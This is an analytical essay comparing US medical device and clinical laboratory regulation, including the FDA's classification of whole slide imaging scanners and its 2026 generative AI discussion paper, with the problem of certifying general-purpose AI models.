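# What medical device validation history teaches about certifying general-purpose AI systems

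## How US law divides devices, laboratories and general-purpose AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, from elastic bandages to pacemakers, including the scanners pathologists use to digitize glass slides. A sister agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), certifies the laboratories that test blood, urine and tissue. Over several decades, the two agencies have developed detailed methods for determining whether an instrument or test works. People who want oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the device system as a template. *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), by NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, suggests that a version of the FDA's premarket notification could suit limited-risk AI systems, but cautions that it might also slow development.

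A regulator certifies a product for a stated use, but the most capable AI models have no single stated use. One model may draft a contract, write software and comment on a mammogram. Existing US law offers part of the answer to what a regulator could certify about such a model, because it provides for certifying organisations as well as products.

### What makes something a device

The legal definition of a device depends on its intended purpose. The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant, in vitro reagent (a substance for testing specimens outside the body) or similar article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Components and accessories count too. The definition excludes some kinds of software and articles that work mainly by chemical action in the body. *FDA Regulation of Medical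 Devices* (Sarata, 2023) lists health administration programs and certain clinical support tools as examples of excluded software.

Whether a product is a medical device under US law depends on its intended use, meaning the purpose, user, patient group and specimen for which the maker offers it, as the maker's claims and conduct show. A camera sold for holiday photographs is not a medical device, but the same camera probably is one if another company offers it for examining skin lesions.

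A device's intended purpose also determines what its maker has to prove. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, the FDA judges whether a device is safe and effective for the people the maker intends it for, under the conditions of use in its labelling, and weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk. The usual evidence is well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones where appropriate. The agency may accept other valid scientific evidence if qualified experts could fairly conclude from it that the device will do what its maker claims. The FDA does not have to find that a device is safe in general, or safe for every use a buyer might think of.

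### Risk classes and routes to market

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 created three risk classes. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only general controls. These apply to nearly all devices and require companies to register their factories, list their products, follow good manufacturing practice and report injuries. Class II devices, such as stethoscopes, also need special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of device. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* lists performance standards, patient registries, special labelling and premarket data as examples. Class III devices, such as silicone gel breast implants, need general controls and premarket approval.

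A device's class depends on how much regulators know about it as well as how dangerous it is. A device belongs in class II when general controls fall short and there is enough information to write special controls to fill the gap. It belongs in class III when that information is missing and the stakes are high: the device supports life, is substantially important in preventing impairment of health, or carries a potential unreasonable risk of injury. A poorly understood device with low stakes can be in class I. New types of device are the major exception, because they start in class III automatically, however harmless they look. This rule matters for generative AI devices, on which the FDA issued a paper in 2026.

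Most class I devices need no review before sale. Most class II devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its product is what FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* calls "substantially equivalent" to a product already legally on sale, known as the predicate. This costs much less than proving safety and effectiveness from scratch. A device does not qualify if it has no predicate, if it has a new intended use, or if its technology differs from the predicate's in a way that raises different questions of safety and effectiveness.

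A maker whose device has low or moderate risk and no predicate can ask for De Novo classification. The maker recommends class I or class II, explains why the controls of that class would be sufficient and, for class II, proposes the special controls. If the FDA agrees, it authorises the device and writes a classification regulation for the whole type, and later makers can use the device as their predicate. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, a device that the agency turns down stays in class III and the maker may not legally sell it.

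Most class III devices go through premarket approval, the most demanding of the three routes. The applicant cannot rely on a predicate device and must supply evidence that its own device is safe and effective under the conditions of use it proposes.

All of these routes depend on the FDA being able to describe the type of product it is reviewing. Sarata counts more than 1,700 generic device types, and the regulation for each includes a general description of its intended use. Some types are quite narrow, such as "genetic health risk assessment system," which covers the consumer DNA tests that 23andMe pioneered. It is hard to see which type would fit a model that can attempt many of the tasks these devices perform, and many unrelated to medicine.

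### Certifying the laboratory

A sound instrument can still produce a wrong result if a technician mislabels a tube, a reagent spoils, or the machine drifts out of calibration. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) address such errors. Under the U.S. Code's *Certification of laboratories*, nobody may accept human specimens for testing unless the laboratory holds a certificate covering that category of test. The certificate lasts at most two years. To keep it, a laboratory that does anything beyond the simplest tests must run a quality control programme, maintain its records and equipment, employ qualified staff, and admit inspectors, who may arrive unannounced.

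A laboratory must also take part in proficiency testing. Three times a year, an approved programme sends it a set of samples to test and grades the results. Staff must handle the samples as they would patients' specimens, except that they may not send them to another laboratory, even if they would routinely do so for a patient.

These rules are stricter for laboratories that do more difficult work. The FDA sorts tests into waived, moderate and high complexity, and CMS's *CLIA Program & Medicare Lab Services* (2024) lists the criteria, which include the training a test requires and how much judgment is needed to interpret the result. Every two years, government surveyors or CMS-approved private accreditation bodies inspect laboratories that do moderate or high complexity tests. They don't routinely inspect laboratories that do only waived tests, such as some pregnancy tests.

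According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the FDA regulates the safety and effectiveness of a test and the quality of its design and manufacture, while CMS regulates the quality of laboratories and of the testing process. Shuren and Hughes, officials at the two agencies, wrote in *FDA and CMS Statement* (2024) that CMS "does not have the expertise to assure that tests work". They were arguing for a larger FDA role, so they had a reason to put it strongly. But the structure of the 1988 law supports their narrower point about the limits of CMS's competence, since its certificate applies to a facility and a category of work.

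Some tests have features of both devices and laboratory services. A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. For example, a hospital might build its own genetic test for a cancer and run it on its own patients without selling a kit. The FDA long held that such tests were devices but mostly chose not to enforce its requirements. In 2025 a federal court held that they are not devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2025).

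### Three questions about any test

Whoever has authority over a test, evaluating it involves three separate questions: whether it measures correctly, whether the result matches the patient's condition, and whether using it helps anyone. The answers can differ widely, as they do for the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein the prostate makes.

Analytical validation checks how well a test measures. If a sample contains 3 nanograms of PSA per millilitre, the test should report very close to 3, and should do so again the next day with a different operator and a fresh batch of reagent. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the Biomarker Working Group of the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, defines analytical validation as covering a test's technical performance and expressly excludes its usefulness.

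Clinical validation tests whether a result corresponds to disease. PSA also rises with benign enlargement of the prostate and with infection, so a laboratory could measure it perfectly and still mislead a doctor about cancer. To check, researchers need patients whose true condition is known from another method, usually biopsy. They also need to choose a threshold, and a lower one catches more cancers but sends more men without cancer for biopsies.

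Clinical utility is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing outcomes for people with and without the test. A large European trial enrolled about 162,000 men aged 55 to 69 and offered one group regular PSA tests, with a biopsy for readings above 3 nanograms per millilitre. After a median of nine years, deaths from prostate cancer were about 20% lower among the men invited to screening, according to a 2026 review, *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era*. Doctors had also diagnosed the disease in 8.2% of them, against 4.8% of the control group, and much of the difference was low-risk cancer that may never have needed finding. The benefit looks smaller in absolute terms. *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults*, a systematic review, pooled results from three trials and found 0.96 fewer prostate cancer deaths per 1,000 men invited, over 9.5 to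 22 years of follow-up. Reasonable people disagree about whether that is worth the extra biopsies and treatment, and better measurement would not settle the disagreement.

US law does not require an answer to all three questions. CLIA requires a laboratory to show analytical validity for a test it develops itself, but not clinical validity, as the laboratory medicine society ADLM has pointed out. FDA review covers both. Neither system generally requires evidence of clinical utility, so an accurate test can be sold legally without anyone knowing whether it benefits patients. *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics*, a 2013 review, notes that makers need not demonstrate clinical utility for clearance or approval, although insurers increasingly want to see it before they pay.

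For an AI model that does many things, the difficulties start with the middle question. Testers can check whether the model answers a fixed set of prompts consistently. To check whether its answers are right, they first have to decide what it is supposed to be right about. For a PSA test, that is already defined by its intended use.

### General-purpose models and what certification means

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and firms build it into many products. People also call it a foundation model when others build on it. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, examined what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of such a model and the chatbot ChatGPT as one of the products built on it. The institute thought the risks of these models might match or exceed those of class III devices.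 It also found the FDA's approach an awkward fit, because "Medical devices are not general purpose" and the FDA mostly assesses safety and efficacy in narrow contexts.

These models reach people in several ways, and the differences matter a lot to a regulator. With a hosted service, the developer runs the model on its own computers and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, replace the model overnight or switch it off. Other developers release the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines and retrain it, including in ways that remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Another firm can also use a hosted service or downloaded weights to build its own product, such as a tool that drafts a doctor's notes, and add its own instructions,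 data and interface.

Device law works best for finished products, because the seller's claims establish an intended use and the seller can be held to it. A general chatbot may come with no medical claim, even though some of its users ask about their symptoms every day. If a model's weights are downloadable, the person running it may also have altered it, so it is not obvious who the maker is.

Reviewing only finished products could miss faults in a model that thousands of them share, because no single product review is well placed to find those faults. A reviewer who looks only at the model, however, cannot know what each firm will do with it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted an approval gate for the model and, in high-risk areas, another for the application. That covers both gaps in principle, but it leaves open what the first gate would test.

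Some of the confusion comes from using "certification" for several different activities. Strictly, certification is a formal finding by a regulator or an authorised body that a product meets stated requirements for a stated purpose. Evaluation means running a model through tests and recording what it does, and the result need not lead to any action. An auditor compares a product or a firm's conduct with a standard and reports the gaps. The report may inform a certification decision, but it is not one. A licence is permission to carry on an activity, usually given to a person or an organisation.

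US medical regulation partly mixes certification with licensing. When the FDA clears a device, it both makes a finding about the product and permits its sale. A CLIA certificate, despite its name, works more like a licence, because a laboratory cannot lawfully accept specimens without one and the certificate does not guarantee the clinical meaning of any particular test.

A government could follow the CLIA pattern and license AI developers without deciding what their models are for. It would inspect their staff, records and testing, and give them all the same problems to solve. To certify a model itself, it would have to name a purpose and a requirement. It could certify that the model performs an ordinary task, such as transcribing English radiology dictation, with errors below a fixed rate. That is testable, but it leaves nearly everything else the model can do unexamined. The government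 could instead certify that the model avoids a hazard, such as giving useful help with making a dangerous pathogen, even when skilled testers try to trick it. This finding would apply whatever users wanted the model for, but it would cover only that danger and could miss tricks the testers didn't try.

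## How a new kind of device gets a risk class

How much evidence a US device maker needs depends largely on the device's risk class. Familiar kinds of device already have a class, but the FDA has to work one out for a new kind. For whole slide imaging, this took from 2009 to 2017. These systems turn a glass slide of tissue into a digital image that a pathologist reads on a screen. They do the job of a microscope, which is a class I device, but for years the agency put them in class III, the highest-risk class, which also includes silicone breast implants.

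### What replaced the microscope

The first system the FDA authorised, the Philips IntelliSite Pathology Solution, consists of a scanner, image management software and a display. *Philips IntelliSite Pathology Solution*, the consultancy Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes how they work together. A technician checks the slides and loads up to 300 in racks. The scanner takes a low-power picture of each slide, finds the tissue, and scans it at 0.25 micrometres per pixel, equivalent to a microscope's 40x objective. It then compresses the image into Philips's own file format and sends it over the laboratory's network to the software, where the pathologist can move around the slide and zoom in. The pathologist does all the interpreting, as the system does not look for cancer or measure anything.

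Before the pathologist sees the image, the scanner may still focus badly, shift the colours, join strips of the image in the wrong place or miss a fragment of tissue. The pathologist will probably notice a blurred image, but may not notice that a piece of the biopsy is missing.

### How the scanner landed in class III

On 22 and 23 October 2009, the FDA asked an advisory panel whether pathologists could safely use whole slide imaging (WSI) systems for primary diagnosis, the first diagnosis that guides a patient's care. In the opening presentation, FDA scientific reviewer Tremel Faison said these systems did not qualify for the class I exemption from 510(k) review. Makers had some reason to hope for light regulation, because the FDA exempts ordinary microscopes from that review. *The FDA States, WSI Systems Are Not Class I Exempt* (Lowe, 2009) reports that Faison compared the scanner to a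 surgical laser. A scalpel can be a class I device, but a laser that makes the same cut works differently and may carry different risks, so it loses the exemption.

That left 510(k) clearance or premarket approval. *Where will FDA land on whole-slide digital?* (Lusky, 2009) reports that a company with more than $100 million in sales would pay the FDA $4,000 to review a 510(k) application and $217,787 to review one for premarket approval. Premarket approval would also almost certainly require a large clinical study. Ole Eichhorn of Aperio, a scanner maker, argued that the device was a tool for seeing, like a microscope, since it never reported "cancer or no cancer". He thought the panel was leaning towards 510(k).

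The College of American Pathologists was more worried about small errors. It calculated that if scanners made breast cancer diagnosis one percent less precise, doctors would misdiagnose another 6,000 to 10,000 patients a year. Some laboratories were already using scanners for primary diagnosis. Paul Valenstein, who presented the College's position, told Lusky that little was known about how those laboratories had checked that the scanners worked.

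By February 2012 the FDA had settled on class III. The slides for *FDA Regulation of Whole Slide Imaging (WSI) Devices* (Faison, 2012), a talk to a federal advisory committee on laboratories, explain why. The scanner had the same intended use as a microscope, but its new technology and its role in diagnosing cancer took it out of the class I exemption. It could not enter class II through a 510(k) because it had no predicate. The FDA had cleared other devices that used digital images, but only for narrow jobs such as counting blood cells or scoring a breast cancer marker, whereas pathologists would use the scanner on almost any surgical specimen. The agency also did not "currently see" how special controls could manage the risks, so the scanner needed premarket approval.

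Some in the field found this absurd. *Regulators regulating digital scanners* (Kaplan, 2012) reposted a trade magazine article that described class III, or even class II, as "overkill—like dropping a V8 engine into an Amish buggy". The FDA's position was easier to defend on legal grounds than as a judgment that scanners were dangerous, because the law can put a high-stakes device in class III simply because too little is known about it. Faison's slides listed open questions rather than cases of patients harmed by scanners. The questions included whether the images were good enough for every kind of specimen and whether moving around a slide on a screen changed how pathologists worked.

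### The move to class II

In January 2016 the Digital Pathology Association, an industry group, advised makers of whole slide imaging devices to submit De Novo requests (Kaplan, 2016, *DPA Recommends Whole Slide Imaging Manufacturers Submit De Novo Applications*). Until then it had told them to prepare for premarket approval. The new advice came out of discussions with the FDA, according to CAP Today's *FDA open to whole-slide imaging as class II device*. *Current State of the Regulatory Trajectory for Whole Slide Imaging Devices* (2017), a review, gives the association's regulatory task force a major share of the credit.

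Lobbying was probably only part of the explanation. In April 2016 the FDA published guidance on how to test a scanner's technical performance, component by component. Four years earlier the agency had not seen how special controls could work, but this guidance supplied much of their content.

The FDA granted Philips's De Novo request, DEN160056, in April 2017, after a study of about 2,000 cases found that diagnoses from the system's images were comparable to those from glass slides. The decision summary is titled "Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation" because the law automatically placed the system in class III until the FDA decided otherwise.

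For years, European laboratories could buy scanners for diagnosis that carried a CE mark, the maker's sign that a product meets EU requirements, under a directive on diagnostic devices. *Digital Pathology*, a review of the field, explains that the mark rested essentially on the manufacturer's own declaration. Philips, Roche, Leica, Hamamatsu and 3DHISTECH all sold scanners this way. A later EU regulation requires makers to submit reports on scientific validity and on analytical and clinical performance, which brings Europe closer to the American approach.

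Europe got scanners sooner because it required less proof beforehand. To judge whether the American delay was pointless, we would need to know how often European pathologists missed something on a screen that they would have seen on glass, and a self-declaration system doesn't automatically produce that information.

### What the special controls require

The Philips decision created a regulation, 21 CFR 864.3700, that covers the whole type of device. FDA published it in the Federal Register as *Classification of the Whole Slide Imaging System* (2018). The special controls address the questions in Faison's slides fairly directly.

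To deal with poor images, a maker must describe and bench test up to eleven components, from the slide feeder and light source to the file format and display. It must also test the assembled system for colour, resolution, focus, tissue coverage, stitching errors and speed. Several pathologists must then read images from several machines at several sites to show that the same tissue feature looks the same each time.

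To address the risk of misdiagnosis, the maker must supply a clinical study showing that reading slides on the screen is noninferior to reading them through an optical microscope, meaning worse by no more than a set margin. The study compares how often each method leads to a major disagreement with a reference diagnosis, such as the one the hospital originally issued. The maker must also study how people use the interface, to address the concern about moving around a slide with a mouse.

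The remaining controls concern the label, which must list the type of tissue and the components of the system, and state that a qualified pathologist is responsible for the validity of the interpretation. It must also include an instruction for pathologists to go back to the glass slide if they doubt what they see. This instruction is a powerful safeguard and easy to follow because the slide is still available, but it doesn't help when a pathologist is confident in a wrong interpretation.

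The regulation lists what to test but mostly doesn't specify what counts as passing. It sets no minimum resolution or maximum rate of disagreement, so FDA reviewers have to judge those case by case.

### Predicate chains

Once the Philips system was in class II, other makers could use it as a predicate. The Digital Pathology Association told its members in *WSI Device Clearances After the Philips De Novo Classification* that they could now use the 510(k) route if they met the special controls. A second system followed in 2019, and in 2024 alone the FDA made nine findings of substantial equivalence for whole slide imaging devices, according to *Laboratory-developed tests and in vitro diagnostics*, a regulatory overview. Philips also benefited, as the FDA cleared another version of its system on 20 September 2019, 30 days after receiving the application (FDA, 2019).

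The well-known weakness of this route is drift, in which small losses of safety add up over successive devices. A maker compares its device with a predicate, which an earlier maker compared with another predicate, and so on. Suppose the FDA tolerates a new scanner that leads to one more serious error per 100 cases than its predicate. After five generations, a scanner could lead to five more serious errors per 100 cases than the original, even though each step looked acceptable. DePuy's ASR metal-on-metal hip, a common cautionary example, reached American patients through a chain of predicates without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after too many of the implants failed.

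Special controls are the standard reply, and a good one for scanners. The clinical study in 21 CFR 864.3700 compares the new scanner with an optical microscope, not the previous scanner. Microscopes don't get worse as the chain gets longer, so the errors in the example could not accumulate in the same way.

This protection has two gaps. The first is that the regulation calls for the clinical study and the other performance data "as appropriate", so the FDA can accept less, and makers have a strong incentive to ask it to. FDA's *Digital Pathology Program* says that the agency's marketing decisions still rely heavily on costly clinical studies, and that the field lacks standard methods for linking a scanner's technical performance to its clinical performance. Until those methods exist, dropping the study removes the comparison that stops the drift. The second gap is that special controls cover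 only the failures their writers anticipated.

### The FDA's 2026 risk matrix

A company with a new kind of medical AI product starts where Philips did, in class III by default. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on products that use AI to produce text, images or other content. Comments were due by 19 October under docket FDA-2026-N-7874, and *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, counted more than 500.

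The paper has no legal force. The FDA says it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect from applicants. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA already has legal authority to do what it discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019 and the key guidance followed years later.

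Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device yet. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not, although it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to a product from UpDoc, cleared through a 510(k) in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation, backed by a fixed protocol. The two accounts may differ only in what they count as a generative AI device. UpDoc obtained clearance by keeping the model's task narrow and putting a clinician in charge.

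The paper's main idea about risk is a grid with two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels: giving information without directing anyone, giving information that directs action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how harmful it would be to rely on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is therefore less risky than software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

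A function's position depends on what it does in practice. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output becomes more directive as it gets more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it less directive. The FDA is also considering placing functions higher on the consequences axis when users can't check their output. This may apply to much of what a chatbot tells patients. Needless hospital visits are also a harm, so a function that sends everyone to hospital isn't considered safe.

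Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, likens the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison is only partly right, because less supervision makes it less likely that someone will catch an error but doesn't show how often the software makes one. As a result, two chatbots with very different error rates could be in the same cell.

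Suppose a company offered one chatbot for three medical uses, which the table places using examples from the FDA's paper.

| What the chatbot does | How independently it acts | If the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Gives information that directs action | Towards the limited end |
| Tells a person with chest pain whether to go to hospital | Gives information that directs action | Towards the severe end |
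| Starts a stroke patient on a clot-dissolving drug | Acts alone | Towards the severe end |

The same model, with the same weights, could do all three. The last would need a connection to the hospital's ordering system, but the first two could happen in one conversation if the person with the rash mentioned a tight chest. The FDA wants to assess a chatbot over realistic conversations, because one that begins with general information can end up telling a patient what to do. But a general-purpose model doesn't fit in a single cell. The scanner had a milder version of this problem, since pathologists could put almost any tissue under it, so the FDA limited which specimens the authorisation covered.

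### Why the matrix does not give a class

Covington complained that it is unclear how the grid maps onto classes I, II and III. It also noted that the paper does not specify how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or which generative AI functions are devices.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) went further. It supported using the two axes to guide risk management and decide how much evidence to ask for, but argued that they cannot by themselves determine a device's class, predicate or route to market, which existing law governs. It warned the FDA against letting the grid become a new classification system in practice. It also raised the concern that if requirements jumped between cells, companies would design products to fall just inside the less demanding one. The Chamber's members include device makers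 and AI developers, who would bear the cost of a stricter system.

I think the history of the scanner shows that the Chamber is right about the law.

 

Between 2012 and 2017, the FDA lowered the scanner's class from III to II because it had become satisfied that special controls could manage the risk. The scanner's place on a grid like this one would not have changed, since it showed a pathologist an image throughout and a bad image could always lead to a missed cancer. To predict a device's class, the grid would need a third axis for how well regulators understand and can control the ways the device fails. Generative AI would currently score badly on that axis, even for some uses where a mistake would do limited harm.

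### Classing the model instead of the use

A government could avoid the problem of many cells by classing the model itself, based on the amount of computation used to train it or on tests of what it can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order of June 2026 instead sets a capability threshold for frontier models.

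Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can work it out before release, without deciding what the model is for. But classing models by compute is a bit like classing scanners by their number of pixels. The pixel count is objective and related to performance, yet it doesn't show whether a pathologist will miss a tumour. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. Nor does training compute account for abilities that a model gains after training, for instance when another company connects it to new tools.

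Testing capability directly is closer to what regulators care about, especially for dangers such as help with making a pathogen. Classifying by intended use misses these dangers almost entirely, because no company would list them as an intended use. But a class based on capability tests, like a certificate that a model avoids a hazard, is limited by how good the testers are.

A less capable model can also be riskier. A small, weak model might fall below every threshold for frontier models, yet be a worse choice than a strong one for deciding which stroke patients get a clot-dissolving drug, because the danger there comes from the model's mistakes. Only a classification system based on use would catch that danger.

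## Intended use: how a claim sets what must be proved

A classification system based on use needs a way to establish what a product's use is. In US device law, the maker mostly decides this by choosing what to claim. A broader claim opens a bigger market but takes more evidence to support. Relying on claims works for scanners and blood tests, because laboratories want to know exactly what they are buying, but it works much less well for chatbots, which can attract people with medical questions without making a medical claim.

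### How the FDA establishes intent

Under 21 CFR 801.4, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), intended use means the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. FDA officials can infer this intent from the company's labelling and advertising, what its sales staff told customers, and how it designed and distributed the product, so they don't have to find out what executives privately hoped for. A camera without medical labelling would therefore probably still count as a medical device if the company sold it only to dermatology clinics and its sales staff talked about melanoma.

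In 2021 the FDA reworded the rule so that a maker's expressions are one way to show its intent, where previously they determined it. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), a law firm's analysis, concludes that promotional claims are "no longer the linchpin" and that the FDA can find an intended use without any. A written claim is still the easiest evidence to produce.

The rule is less clear about makers who know that customers use a product for something other than its stated purpose. Such knowledge can count as evidence of intent, but the FDA will not conclude that a firm intends a new use solely because it knows that health care providers are using its device that way. This protection applies to devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification. It does not mention products the agency has never reviewed or use by the general public,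 and a consumer chatbot involves both.

A product's intended use can also change after its maker sells it. A distributor who offers it for a different purpose must supply labelling for that purpose. By the same logic, a firm that builds a stroke triage service on a general-purpose model can give its service a medical use that the model's developer never claimed.

### From the claim to the study

Much of the study of the Philips pathology scanner follows from its one-paragraph statement of intended use. According to Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision summary, the system is an aid for pathologists who review images of surgical pathology slides made from formalin-fixed, paraffin-embedded tissue, which is preserved in a formaldehyde solution, set in wax, sliced thinly and stained. The statement also limits the system to slides that a pathologist could otherwise read through an ordinary light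 microscope.

The type of slide in the claim determined the study population, 1,992 consecutive surgical cases from four sites. The claim also referred to ordinary microscopy, so the study used that as the comparator. Because the system was an aid to pathologists, the study measured the diagnoses pathologists made with it. If Philips had claimed that its software could find cancer by itself, investigators would have had to count the cancers the software missed, and the existing study could not have provided that count.

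The statement excludes frozen sections, cytology specimens, and any blood or bone marrow specimens that are not formalin-fixed and paraffin-embedded. Each differs from an ordinary surgical slide in ways that could affect the result.

Surgeons request frozen sections during an operation, for example to find out whether they have removed all of a tumour. A technician freezes the tissue and cuts it within minutes. Ice crystals can distort the cells, and the slices are often thicker and less even than those cut from wax-embedded tissue, which makes them harder to scan in focus. Scanning must also be quick because the patient is under anaesthetic. The surgeon may act on a wrong answer before anyone can check it against a wax section. A study of this use would need frozen slides and a realistic time limit, and would probably use the later diagnosis from wax sections as its reference.

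Cytology specimens are loose cells, such as those from a cervical smear or a needle biopsy of the thyroid. The cells can lie in clumps at different depths. A pathologist using a microscope can focus up and down through a clump, but a scan that records only one depth doesn't allow this. A study would have to establish how many depths the scanner needs to record, and whether pathologists using the scans still find a few abnormal cells among thousands of normal ones.

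In blood smears and liquid bone marrow samples, pathologists distinguish some blood cells by the texture of the nucleus or by tiny granules. They often use a 100x objective to see these details, but the Philips scanner's resolution is equivalent to 40x. Laboratories also stain these samples differently from ordinary surgical slides, so evidence that the scanner reproduces the colours of surgical slides doesn't show that it reproduces the colours of these samples.

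Philips had not shown that the scanner works on the excluded specimens. It may work on them, but a laboratory can't tell from the label whether it does.

### Why accuracy does not travel between uses

Even when the specimen and instrument stay the same, a test can be useful for one group of people and misleading for another. Suppose a test has 99% sensitivity, so it flags 99 of every 100 people who have a disease. It also has 99% specificity, so it clears 99 of every 100 people who don't. A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely it is that they have the disease. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease:

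PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table shows what happens when 100,000 people take the test.

| Prevalence | People with the disease | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The test is identical in every row. The top row might resemble a specialist clinic, where patients have symptoms and a referral, and the bottom row might resemble a screening programme for healthy adults. In the screening programme, about ten of every eleven people who test positive are healthy. If doctors treated everyone who tested positive there as they would treat the clinic's patients, the test could do more harm than good.

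The real difference is often larger than this, because sensitivity and specificity can change as well. Patients in a specialist clinic tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, so a test may miss more cases in a screening programme than it did in the clinic's study. An intended use therefore has to name the people to be tested as well as the disease.

### When a narrower use is a new use

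Makers often want to add a specific claim to a device that already has a general one. A competitor may have a more specific label, or doctors may have adopted a particular use and want it on the label for insurance and liability reasons. FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998) explains how the agency decides whether the general claim already covers the specific one.

The guidance ranks diagnostic claims by how specific they are. The most general claim is that a device measures or shows something, such as a heart rate or an image. A more specific claim names a group of patients or part of the body. Claims about a clinical purpose, such as screening, are more specific still, followed by claims about an effect on patients' health, such as fewer deaths from breast cancer.

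FDA reviewers then consider seven things:

- whether the specific use brings new risks
- whether it affects public health much more than the general use
- whether doctors already understand it as part of the general use
- whether the same measures of success apply
- whether the device is a tool for the doctor or is itself the treatment
- whether it needs another product to work safely
- whether changes to its design make it less suitable for its general use

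There is no scoring system, and the FDA declined to draw a bright line. Its examples are more informative than the criteria.

| Device and general use | Added use | Covered by the general use? |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound for evaluating soft tissue | Distinguishing small parts such as tendons and nerves | Yes |
| Ultrasound for evaluating soft tissue | Helping to tell benign from malignant breast lesions | No |
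| Antibody test for *H. pylori* bacteria in ulcer patients | The same test in children with ulcers | Yes |
| Factor VII blood test for a rare clotting deficiency | Predicting stroke in adults without symptoms | No |
| Laser for resurfacing skin | Removing wrinkles | Yes |
| Laser for cutting and sealing soft tissue | Correcting short sight | No |

The breast claim failed because a false negative could lead a doctor to postpone a biopsy. The Factor VII test is a real example of the prevalence problem. Its maker wanted to change the intended population from a small group with a suspected rare disorder to a large group of apparently healthy adults, some of whom might have invasive procedures because of the result.

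The FDA has also been flexible about specific claims. It let condom makers claim protection against HIV based on a general claim about sexually transmitted disease that predated the discovery of HIV. It did so because condoms block HIV in the same way as other infections and the potential benefit to public health was very large. The agency says it clears the vast majority of specific claims that makers base on a general one. When it decides that a claim is a new intended use, the maker needs premarket approval or a De Novo classification.

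A developer with a general clearance for an AI model, perhaps for "supporting clinical decisions", probably could not treat every medical question as a specific case of that use. Under the 1998 guidance, diagnosing a particular disease ordinarily falls outside a general use, and many people would ask the model for such a diagnosis, such as whether a lump is cancer. A general clearance works for a scalpel because the surgeon still decides where to cut, whereas a model's answer may determine the decision.

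### Off-label use

Doctors may lawfully use a device outside its authorised intended use. Federal law protects a practitioner's authority to use any legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. A pathologist could therefore read a frozen section on the Philips scanner without the FDA's permission, although the laboratory would still have to check for itself that this was safe.

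There are good reasons for this freedom. Studies take years, and perhaps nobody will ever pay for one on a rare disease. The doctor has examined the patient, has professional training and can lose a licence for reckless decisions.

The maker has a different incentive, so the law treats it differently. Promoting an unauthorised use is evidence of a new intended use, for which the device has neither authorisation nor adequate directions. Without this restriction, a maker could prove the easiest claim and then advertise the most profitable one. The US constitution's protection of commercial speech limits the restriction. In 2012 a federal appeals court threw out the conviction of a drug salesman, Alfred Caronia, over his promotion of off-label uses.

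People who describe asking ChatGPT medical questions as off-label use overstate the safeguards. Off-label use involves a device that the FDA has found acceptable for some purpose and a clinician who takes responsibility for using it differently. When someone at home asks a general chatbot about chest pain, the FDA has not found the chatbot acceptable for any purpose, and no clinician is responsible for its use.

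### What a disclaimer can do

Some laboratory suppliers sell reagents without any diagnostic claim, and chatbot developers can take a similar approach. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can use people's health records to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. In its announcement, the company said the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

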